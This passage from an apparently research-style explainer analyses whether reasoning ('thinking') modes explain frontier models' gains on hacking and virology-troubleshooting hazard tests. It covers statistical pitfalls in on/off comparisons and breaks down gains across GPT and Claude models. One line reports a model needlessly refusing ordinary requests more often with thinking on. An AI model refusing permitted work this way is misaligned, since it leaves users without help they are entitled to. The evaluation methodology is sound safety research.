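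Open-ended ProtocolQA held out for longer. Deep research had the best score in February 2025, at 28%, still well below the median expert.

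## What can make an on/off comparison misleading?

An on/off comparison can mislead when the two runs differ in more than thinking, or when the test has too few tasks to separate a real gap from luck. Most of the faults in the published runs make thinking look less useful than it is. The thinking-on run may be allowed too little thinking, or the thinking-off run may still reason in its other output. Giving both runs the same step limit makes thinking look more useful than it is, because the thinking-on run can write far more text in the same number of steps.

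### Too little room to think

A tight token limit can make thinking appear to hurt a model's performance when it actually helps. This happened when Mayoral-Vilches gave alias3-micro, a small Alias Robotics model, 478 multiple-choice questions about malware reports. With thinking off and 128 tokens per answer, the model got 47 right. With thinking on and 1,536 tokens per answer, it got 20 right, but it gave a valid answer to only 51 questions, probably because it kept running out of tokens.

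Mayoral-Vilches then enforced a fixed answer format and let the thinking-on run write its final answer in a separate request. Every answer in both modes was now valid, and the model scored 123 with thinking on and 99 with it off. The measured effect of thinking went from a loss of 27 questions to a gain of 24, with no change to the model.

The CyberGym comparison may have a milder version of this fault. Its Claude models could think for only 2,048 tokens at a time. If that wasn't enough to follow a bug through a large codebase, their small gains understate how much thinking can help.

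An on/off comparison can also be misleading if the agent stops thinking after its first tool call. Wang and colleagues disabled tool use for the Claude models for this reason. A tester who missed the problem would have compared a single round of thinking with none, and probably found little difference.

Newer Claude models can think between tool calls automatically, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*. But in a code example for Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic tells developers to have the scaffold send every earlier thinking block back unchanged with each follow-up request. An older scaffold that strips out those blocks could worsen the model's performance in the thinking-on run without anyone noticing.

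### Reasoning with thinking off

An on/off comparison also understates the effect of thinking when the model still reasons in the thinking-off run. With thinking off, small Qwen3 models often reason in their visible answers. How much a hybrid model does this depends partly on its training, so two models with the same switch can reason by very different amounts when thinking is off. In a study of hybrid training, Wang and colleagues found a recipe that cut the average thinking-off answer to a set of mathematics problems from 1,085 tokens to 585. Occurrences of words such as "wait" fell from 5,917 to 522, and accuracy held up in both modes.

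Later training can make a model think even when thinking is switched off. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, trained three small hybrid models to do better at competition mathematics with thinking off. They wanted to know whether the models had learned to solve problems directly or had started thinking again.

Liu and Honavar averaged each original model's internal activations in the two modes and took the difference as the direction from not thinking to thinking. Training had moved the thinking-off runs along this direction. When they shifted the activations of nine improved models back by the distance each had moved, the models lost between 42% and 79% of their improvement. Shifting the original models' activations forward, without any training, reproduced most of the improvement. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that training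 in one mode can shift the boundary between the two.

If a developer trains the thinking-off mode heavily, the model may therefore score almost the same in both modes, partly because both now rely on similar reasoning. Liu and Honavar tested only mathematics, on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so we don't know how far this applies to large models doing agent work.

Agents can still reason outside the thinking block when thinking is switched off. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) sorts agents' output into eight kinds of action, one of which is interpreting results. The share of visible output spent on interpretation was highest when reasoning was off. The agents seem to have moved some of that work from the thinking block into their visible output.

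Some scaffolds prompt the model to write out its reasoning, through ReAct's written thoughts or the "think" tool. Anthropic introduced that tool as a "dedicated space for structured thinking" and credited it with large improvements in multi-step tool use. The company now recommends extended thinking instead in most cases, because it offers similar benefits. If so, a run with thinking off and a "think" tool available loses little of the benefit of thinking.

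If an agent can still take notes with thinking off, the comparison is a realistic test of what a user loses by switching thinking off, but a poor test of how much reasoning contributes to hacking skill.

### Equal steps, unequal tokens

In CyberGym's 100 allowed steps, a Claude or Qwen run could write about 410,000 tokens with thinking on and about 205,000 with it off. The thinking-off run could not use the difference for more steps or a second attempt, so the comparison may make thinking look like a better use of computing power than it is.

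Changing the amount of thinking can also change how many steps an agent takes. On *CoworkerBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents working inside a simulated organization, models at higher effort used up to 56.9 times as many reasoning tokens per run and up to 3.8 times as many turns. Some of the benefit of higher effort there could come from the extra turns rather than from better thinking.

Other models act less when they think more. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports results for Kimi K3.1 Pro on a group of tasks where it had to notice a problem that nobody had assigned to it. At high effort, the model wrote 26% more output tokens but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, and its pass rate fell from 52% to 27%. It also read less of the shared workspace where it could have found the problem.

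A tester also cannot assume that less thinking means fewer tokens, because an agent that reasons less may search for longer. On *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which tests how agents search for a working sequence of tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro used nearly the same number of tokens at every effort level. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 used more tokens per solved task at low effort (13,274) than at high effort (11,652).

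Time limits usually work against thinking, and may explain why DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did worse on CyberGym at maximum effort than at high effort.

Giving both runs the same number of steps shows whether thinking helps the agent achieve more with the same number of actions. If the runs instead get the same number of tokens, thinking leaves fewer for actions, so the comparison shows whether thinking is the better use of those tokens. A model could easily do well in one comparison and badly in the other.

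### Refusals, early exits and misread answers

A model can fail a task it has the skill to do, for example by refusing it, and such failures may be more common in one mode. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needlessly refused ordinary requests more often with thinking on. The CyberGym and Cybench comparisons don't report refusals by mode, so readers can't correct for them.

Agents that stop early can skew the comparison in either direction. On CyberGym, o4-mini stopped to ask for confirmation, and a hybrid model might do this in only one of its modes. A score alone doesn't show whether an agent gave up, ran out of steps or tried a wrong answer.

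The program that reads the answers can add errors. On Cybench, the standard program accepted the first text that looked like an answer, and Kolibri-1 scored 4 of 171 subtasks. When Mayoral-Vilches rescored the same transcripts with a rule that looked for the answer on the last line, the score rose to 9. Passing mentions of an answer in the model's running commentary still caused 41 of its 50 wrong answers, and 27 of those ended the subtask before the model had run any commands.

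This kind of error probably lowers thinking-off scores more, which would make the gap look too large. With thinking on, a model can try out possible answers inside the thinking block, which the program should ignore. With thinking off, it may try them out in its visible output, and the program may count a rejected guess as final. Cut-off answers, like those in the malware test, mostly lower the thinking-on score and make the gap look too small.

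Zabihi and Pelaseyed show how a tester can tell refusals from other failures. They examined 41 cases where an ordinary model failed a hacking task and a version altered to refuse less succeeded. The ordinary model's run had no recorded finish in 22 cases, ran out of steps in 18, and stopped early in one. Automated reviewers found no refusals in excerpts from those runs. The excerpts left out much of the text, so the reviewers may have missed some, but there was no direct evidence that refusals caused the failures.

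### What happens when a model gets many attempts?

Giving a model many attempts at each problem can close the gap between thinking on and thinking off. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* showed this in April 2025 with a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The tests covered competition mathematics, programming and formal theorem proving, with up to 64 attempts per problem.

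With no limit on tokens, the thinking-off runs did about as well as the thinking-on runs at theorem proving, regardless of the number of attempts. On the other tests, they started behind but caught up as the number of attempts grew. At the largest number of attempts, they matched the thinking-on runs on every test while using between a fifth and a half of the tokens.

The researchers then gave both modes about the same number of tokens. When a run reached its limit, they made the model stop and give a final answer. With fewer than about 3,000 tokens, the model generally scored higher with thinking off, even on a single attempt. With 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, it scored 51.3% with thinking off and 28.9% with thinking on. At about 3,500 tokens, it scored higher with thinking on if each mode had one attempt, but lower if each had two or more. LiveCodeBench was an exception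 because switching thinking off saved few tokens. The model scored higher there with thinking on, even with a single attempt and a small limit.

The 700-token result is partly another case of too little room to think. A model that would normally reason for thousands of tokens is being tested under unusual conditions when it has to answer after 700. The result shows that several quick attempts can be more useful than one interrupted long one, but it doesn't show that thinking is useless.

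None of these tests involved hacking or laboratory biology, but the same arithmetic applies to hazard tests, and it doesn't always make the gap smaller. If each of a model's attempts at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Success rate per attempt, thinking off and on | Gap at pass@1 (points) | Gap at pass@10 (points) | Gap at pass@30 (points) |
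|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% and 20% | 10 | 24 | 4 |
| 1% and 2% | 1 | 9 | 19 |

Giving the model more attempts at each task makes the effect of thinking look smaller on tasks it already solves fairly often, and larger on tasks it almost never solves. A single score at pass@10, as for GPT-4o's hacking challenges, or at pass@30, as for most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, doesn't show which tasks thinking helped with.

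Whether pass@30 is the right measure depends on whether the user can recognize a success. A hacker usually can, since the program crashes or the flag appears, so 29 failures may matter little. Someone with a failed experiment can't check 30 suggested fixes so easily, so pass@1 or a majority vote is probably closer to real use for laboratory troubleshooting. The choice of measure can change the size of the gap. On AIME 2025, also a mathematics competition, thinking off led 53.7% to 40.0% when any correct attempt counted, but by only about 3 points when the researchers took a majority vote of each mode's answers.

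### How large must a gap be?

GPT-5's gain on CyberGym is much too large to be luck. It solved 23 of 300 tasks at minimal effort and 66 at high effort, or 7.7% and 22.0%. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the gap is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *n* is the number of tasks. This comes to about 2.8 points. A rough 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so the gain of 14.3 points could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 20.

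The same calculation leaves the other three models' gains uncertain.

| Model | Solved with less thinking (of 300) | Solved with more thinking (of 300) | Rough 95% interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8 | 14 | −1 to +5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 52 | −3 to +9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53 | 58 | −5 to +8 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 66 | +9 to +20 |

When a model solves about 12% of 300 tasks, a gap of less than about 5 points is hard to tell from noise, but the true gap may not be zero. Thinking might have improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true success rate by 8 points, and the gain would still have been hard to detect with this test.

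A tester can calculate in advance how many tasks a comparison needs, using a standard formula in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores. Again treating the runs as independent, a tester would need about 2,000 tasks in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 12% to 15%, which is more than the 1,507 in CyberGym. Detecting a rise from 12% to 17% would take about 770 per mode.

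These estimates don't use the fact that both modes attempt the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for the model in both modes and others are too hard in both, so they don't show the effect of thinking. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends analyzing the difference on each question, which usually gives a more precise answer than comparing two totals.

### Counting only the disagreements

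McNemar's test is a simple way to compare the two runs on tasks that a model either solves or doesn't. It uses only the tasks that one run solved and the other didn't. If thinking makes no difference, each of these tasks is equally likely to have been solved with thinking on or off. The *p*-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed.

On Cybench, alias3-max solved 17 of 40 full challenges with thinking on and 13 with thinking off. Mayoral-Vilches doesn't report which challenges each run solved, but the result is weak evidence whichever they were. In the case most favorable to thinking, the thinking-on run solved the same 13 and four more. If thinking made no difference, the chance that all four would favor the same run is 2 × (½)⁴, or 0.125, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. If each run solved some challenges that the other didn't,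 say eight with thinking on and four with it off, the *p*-value would be about 0.39.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on CyberGym, it matters much more which tasks each run solved. The published totals are 52 tasks with thinking on and 43 with it off. If the thinking-on run solved the same 43 tasks plus nine more, the *p*-value would be 0.004, which is strong evidence that thinking helped. If it solved 30 tasks that the other run missed but missed 21 that the other run solved, the totals would be the same and the *p*-value would be about 0.26.

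A model will probably fail some tasks with thinking on that it solved with thinking off. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a study of eight models, found that agents at higher effort often fail tasks they solved at lower effort, even when their total score rises. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs. Repeated attempts in each mode would help distinguish these from effects of thinking, because a task with inconsistent results within one mode provides little evidence of a difference between modes.

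A nearly saturated benchmark is also of little use under McNemar's test. The *p*-value can fall below 0.05 only if the two settings give different results on at least six tasks, and with exactly six, all must favor the same setting. In the earlier Alias Robotics tests, alias3 solved 28 of 33 Cybench challenges, leaving only five unsolved. Even if a thinking-on run had solved all 33, the comparison couldn't have reached the threshold.

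The test assumes that tasks are independent, but many aren't. Cybench's 171 subtasks come from 40 challenges, so a model that misunderstands one challenge may fail several subtasks. If results within a challenge had a correlation of 0.5, the 171 subtasks would provide about as much information as 65 independent ones. Zabihi and Pelaseyed had this problem with CVE-Bench, which uses each real-world flaw in two tasks. In one of their comparisons, the *p*-value rose from 0.003 to 0.016 when they treated the two tasks as a unit.

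Testing many models creates another problem, because one of them may show a large gap by luck. Holm's method corrects for this by setting a stricter standard for the smallest *p*-values. Zabihi and Pelaseyed applied it to their four main comparisons, which raised the smallest *p*-value from 0.009 to 0.037. They also found that if a single task had come out as a tie, the corrected value would have been 0.059, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

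### A sound comparison

Zabihi and Pelaseyed's main experiment compares different models, not thinking modes, but its method would suit an on/off test well. They fixed the exact version of each model, gave both models in a pair the same tasks, and published how many tasks both solved, only one solved and neither solved. They ran each task only once per condition, which they list as a limitation. A sound on/off comparison would include:

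1. The same checkpoint (one saved version of the model's weights), scaffold, tasks and scoring program for both runs. Changes to any of these can swamp the effect of thinking. OpenAI's scores for o1-preview rose by as much as 25 points after the company updated its method.
2. One comparison with equal steps and another with equal total tokens. In the second, the thinking-off run can spend what it saves on more steps or more attempts. The thinking-on run needs tokens set aside for its final answer in both.
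3. Several attempts at each task in each mode, with pass@1 reported alongside any pass@k score. Setting the temperature to zero is no substitute, since Zabihi and Pelaseyed warn that results can still vary between runs.
4. Separate counts, for each mode, of refusals, early exits, runs that hit a limit and answers that the scoring program couldn't read. The thinking-off transcripts also need a check for reasoning in visible text or in a note-taking tool.
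5. The result of every attempt at every task, so that other researchers can apply a paired test and group related tasks together.

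## How much of the gain can be credited to reasoning?

Thinking's share of a new model's gain varies too much for any single figure to be useful. On CyberGym, thinking accounts for roughly all of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1, but Claude Sonnet 4 beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 6 points with thinking off in both. For laboratory troubleshooting, the share can't be calculated from the published scores, but thinking seems to matter more for finding the fault in a protocol than for answering virology questions.

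### Dividing a gain in two

A newer model can beat an older one because its weights are better, because it thinks before answering, or both. If the older model doesn't think, then

total gain = training effect + mode effect

The training effect is the new model's score with thinking off minus the older model's score. Despite its name, it covers everything that differs between the two sets of weights, including size and pretraining data. The mode effect is the new model's score with thinking on minus its score with thinking off.

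Suppose an older model solves 10% of tasks, and a newer one solves 18% with thinking off and 20% with it on. Training adds 8 percentage points and thinking adds 2, so thinking accounts for 20% of the total gain.

Calculating reasoning's share of the gain requires scores on the same test from an older model and from a newer model with thinking off and on. Most published comparisons have only two of these three scores. Running the same weights with thinking on and off measures the effect of thinking, but without an older model's score the total gain is unknown. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 gives only the total gain, because o1 has no thinking-off score. OpenAI's stated gains of 8 to 18 points on troubleshooting are total gains of this kind.

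### From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5

Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4.1, which has no thinking mode, solved 9.4% of the tasks in CyberGym. GPT-5 solved 7.7% with thinking off, if we count minimal effort as off, and 22.0% at high effort.

- Total gain: 22.0 − 9.4 = 12.6 points
- Training effect: 7.7 − 9.4 = −1.7 points
- Mode effect: 22.0 − 7.7 = 14.3 points
- Thinking's share: 14.3 ÷ 12.6 = 113%

A share above 100% means that the training effect was negative. At minimal effort, GPT-5 scored 1.7 points lower than the older model, so the gain from thinking covered that deficit as well as the overall gain of 12.6 points.

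The 113% is imprecise because GPT-4.1's score comes from the full set of 1,507 tasks, while both GPT-5 scores come from a subset of 300. GPT-4.1 might have scored higher or lower on the subset. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.4 points higher on the subset than on the full set. If the same were true of GPT-4.1, the total gain would shrink to 10.2 points and thinking's share would rise to 140%.

On the full set, GPT-4.1 solved 141 tasks and GPT-5 at minimal effort solved 117. That gap of 1.6 points has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the training effect could easily be zero. On bugs disclosed after each model's training data ended, GPT-5 at minimal effort scored higher than GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1's 5.6% on those newer bugs is the starting score, thinking would account for 87% of the gain.

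In all of these versions, thinking accounts for most or all of the gain. Its share might be even higher if thinking were fully off, since GPT-5 can do some thinking even at minimal effort.

### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic's next two models show the opposite pattern. With thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% of the full set and Claude Sonnet 4, released about three months later, solved 17.9%. This 6-point gain has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also twice what Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained from switching thinking on.

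On the 300-task subset, Wang and colleagues ran both models in both modes. The results reveal another problem with calculating a share.

| Model | Solved with thinking off | Solved with thinking on | Mode effect (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 52 | +9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53 | 58 | +5 |
| Gain from the newer model | +10 | +6 | |

Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off to Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking on adds 15 tasks. The formula uses the effect of thinking in the newer model, which is 5 tasks, so thinking's share of the gain is a third. But we could just as well turn thinking on in the older model first, which adds 9 tasks, and then change models, which adds 6. Thinking's share would then be 60%.

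Neither order is more correct. Averaging the two results credits thinking with 7 of the 15 tasks, or 47%. With so few tasks, the difference between a third and 60% may be noise, but the same ambiguity arises whenever the older model can also think and gains a different amount from it than the newer model does. GPT-4.1 can't think, so comparing it with GPT-5 avoids this ambiguity.

Anthropic's later models improved far more without extended thinking, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 83% in the company's own tests. The test set-up included a "think" tool, but the rise from 11.9% to 83% didn't depend on extended thinking, which is the mode the on/off comparisons test.

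### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic found only small gains in hacking with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with a thinking mode. If learning to think caused a jump in dangerous skills, we would expect to see it in that model.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Easy hacking tasks | 11 of 23 | 13 of 23 |
| Medium hacking tasks | 2 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
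| Cybench challenges | 14 of 34 | 15 of 34 |

In biology, the two models performed comparably on the Virology Capabilities Test and the expert-written weapons questions, and the newer one scored slightly higher on all four LAB-Bench tasks. The two also performed about equally in Anthropic's trials in which people drafted plans with a model's help.

The gains are too small to work out how much of them came from reasoning. Solving four more of the 36 hacking tasks is a rise of 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 23 points. On Cybench, the total gain was one challenge, so thinking's share would be 100% if switching it on added one challenge and 200% if it added two.

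The small total gain more likely comes from two small effects than from two large ones that cancelled out. For large effects to cancel out, thinking would have had to help a great deal while the rest of the training made the model worse at these tasks. But the graders of the weapons questions saw little benefit from thinking, and they found the answers similar to the older model's.

The gain may be small partly because the older model was already reasoning. Anthropic's hacking set-up prompted the model to reason step by step and reflect on its progress. If the company gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) the same prompts, it compared a model that reasoned because of a prompt with one that had also learned to do so in training. The small gain would then measure how much the extra training added to good prompting, not how much reasoning helps overall.

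### What reasoning training does to the thinking-off score

The mode effect leaves out part of what reasoning training contributes. That training changes the model's weights, so it also changes how well the model performs with thinking off. A fuller account would be

contribution of reasoning training = mode effect + carry-over

The carry-over is the model's thinking-off score minus what the same model would have scored without reasoning training. It is part of the training effect, which also includes the contributions of model size, pretraining data and all other factors.

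Training on reasoning examples can also improve a model's answers with thinking off, and an on/off comparison would miss all of that gain. Measuring it requires a second copy of the model, trained without the reasoning examples. An experiment on copies of a small Qwen model came close to this. With thinking off, the copy trained partly on thinking beat the copy trained only on plain answers by about 24 points in mathematics.

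A hacking agent might benefit in the same way. A model that has learned to check its work and drop a failing plan may do both in its ordinary output, or choose better commands without writing much. Some of Claude Sonnet 4's 6-point gain could have come from these habits. If so, crediting reasoning with a third or even 60% of the gain would be too low. Anthropic hasn't published enough about the training to tell.

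The carry-over can also be negative. If GPT-5 came to depend on long reasoning during training, that would explain its poor score at minimal effort.

If GPT-5 without reasoning training had scored 12% at minimal effort, the carry-over would be −4.3 points, and reasoning training would account for 10 of the 12.6 points gained over GPT-4.1, or 79%. If it had scored 5%, the carry-over would be +2.7 points, and reasoning training would account for 135% of the gain. The 12% and 5% are invented, but the published scores are compatible with either.

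Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has made a similar division for reasoning models in general. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he separated the gain into two parts, the boost from reinforcement learning itself and the boost from the longer reasoning it makes possible, and found that the boost from reinforcement learning was substantially smaller. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that developers typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times as much computation to run the model.

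GPT-5's CyberGym scores fit this pattern well, since it lost nearly all of its advantage when it could do only a little thinking. Claude's scores fit less well. Ord suggests extending the analysis to other companies' models, and the contrast between GPT-5 and Claude is a good reason to do so.

Ord's result is also consistent with reinforcement learning being important. A longer chain of reasoning mainly helps a model that has learned to use it, so the gain can depend on training even if most of it appears only when the model thinks at length. For the same reason, GPT-5's mode effect of 14.3 points doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 would gain 14.3 points if asked to write more.

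### Who credits reasoning, and who credits other things?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and later reached 50%. Reasoning models arrived during that period, but so did larger models, better scaffolds and more training on agent work.

The best-known case for crediting reasoning comes from a series of international assessments chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had just been completed when OpenAI announced early results for its reasoning model o3. Bengio added a note saying that the trends o3 showed "could have profound implications for AI risks" and that earlier advances in science and programming had produced more evidence of risks such as cyber and biological attacks.

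In an October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explicitly attributed recent gains in mathematics, science and software engineering to reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason step by step. It attributed previous advances to larger models. In his foreword, Bengio connected the new training techniques to challenges in biological risk and cybersecurity.

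Bengio and colleagues' claim about causes concerns general skills, and they infer that it also holds for dangerous ones. The inference is reasonable, since finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as repairing one, but it isn't a measurement. They also say that pretraining still matters, noting that in 2025 developers published the four largest models yet by size of training run.

Test results, more than any single statement, support crediting some of the gain to base models, agent training and tools. METR found that R1 did barely better than V3 on agent tasks, and suspected that basic agent training would help R1 considerably. Adapting the scaffold improved the results of an early version of o1 so much that METR didn't treat the model's final score as an upper limit. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports that supervised training on records of agents' work raised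 three open-weight models' CyberGym success rates by an average of 23.76%.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports both views. It says that gains have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation when a model is run, "rather than from increasing model size alone". It also credits better ways of combining models with tools for the rise of more powerful agents. Its section on cyberattacks says that outside testers have reportedly used scaffolds to bring out more hacking ability than pre-release tests had measured. Neither that section nor the one on biological and chemical risks estimates how much each cause contributed.

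Some of this disagreement is about what to call the training. A program can check a captured flag or a crash as easily as a mathematics answer, so a developer can train a hacking agent by the same method that teaches a model to reason. People could call this reasoning training or agent training, and comparing the model with thinking on and off wouldn't settle which name is right.

If "reasoning training" covers all such work, the claim that it drove the gains is very hard to refute. The narrower claim, that models became more dangerous because they think before they act, can be tested against the three cases.

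### Exploitation

The GPT-5 result is the best evidence for the narrower claim. The model's score nearly tripled with more thinking while its weights, scaffold and tools stayed the same, so a better base model or better tools can't explain the difference.

The Claude results suggest the opposite. With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's later models scored much higher still. The small gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet counts somewhat against even the broader claim, because Anthropic had just added reasoning training and the new model solved only a few more tasks. Anthropic may still have been learning how to do this training, with the benefits appearing in later models. The thinking-off scores can't rule this out, because they include any effect of reasoning training that carries over when thinking is off.

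Changes to tools and scaffolds have produced gains similar in size to those from thinking. When Wang and colleagues pooled GPT-4.1's results from four scaffolds, its CyberGym score rose by 9 points, or 71% of the gain from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 at high effort. The comparison favors the scaffolds because pooling gave GPT-4.1 four attempts at each task, while GPT-5 had one. Still, the pooled result shows that GPT-4.1 could already solve many more tasks than it solved in a single run.

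In a more striking example from Anthropic's network tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of four challenges that required it to break into several connected machines. It succeeded in two of three simulated networks, each with 25 to 50 machines, when a specialized program handled the low-level actions. The two sets of challenges differed, so we can't credit the whole difference in results to the program. Still, the networks in the second set were large, and the model struggled to chain steps together when it had to manage everything itself.

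Anthropic attributed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures at attacking websites to weak general reasoning, not to a lack of knowledge about web attacks, so more thinking could well help. OpenAI found that o1 often had good insights but sometimes carried them out poorly. Practice at using tools seems a better remedy for that than more thinking.

Thinking probably explains much of the gain for a model that depends on it, as GPT-5 does, and a small part for the Claude models. Most of the rise in Anthropic's CyberGym scores since early 2025 remains with extended thinking off. We can't say how much of that improvement came from reasoning training, and these scores mainly measure the ability to reproduce known bugs. Of the three cases, only the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet included tasks that required a working attack, and its gain was too small to divide between thinking and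 other improvements.

### Troubleshooting

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the most widely quoted biology result, in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Thinking may have helped o3 reach that score, but a model didn't need a thinking mode to beat people on this kind of test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) had already passed the human baseline on the hardest version of the Virology Capabilities Test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about the same at best.

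We can't calculate how much of o1's gains over GPT-4o came from reasoning, but we can make a rough comparison with GPT-4.5, which improved on GPT-4o without o1's kind of thinking.

| Test | o1's gain over GPT-4o (points) | GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4o (points) | GPT-4.5's gain as a share of o1's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| BioLP-Bench | 13–14 | About 9 | About two-thirds |
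| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 8 | About 2 | About a quarter |

Subtracting GPT-4.5's gain from o1's doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because the two models may have improved for different reasons. But if a larger model without o1's training can make most of the same gain in virology, the evidence that reasoning caused that gain is weak. The evidence is stronger for ProtocolQA, where GPT-4.5 hardly improved.

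Claude 3.7 Sonnet's small lead over its predecessor on LAB-Bench suggests a similar division, because longer thinking helped only on ProtocolQA. Thinking could account for the whole gain on that test. The small gains on reading figures, handling sequences and planning cloning work probably came from training, unless even the shortest thinking Anthropic tested was enough to produce them.
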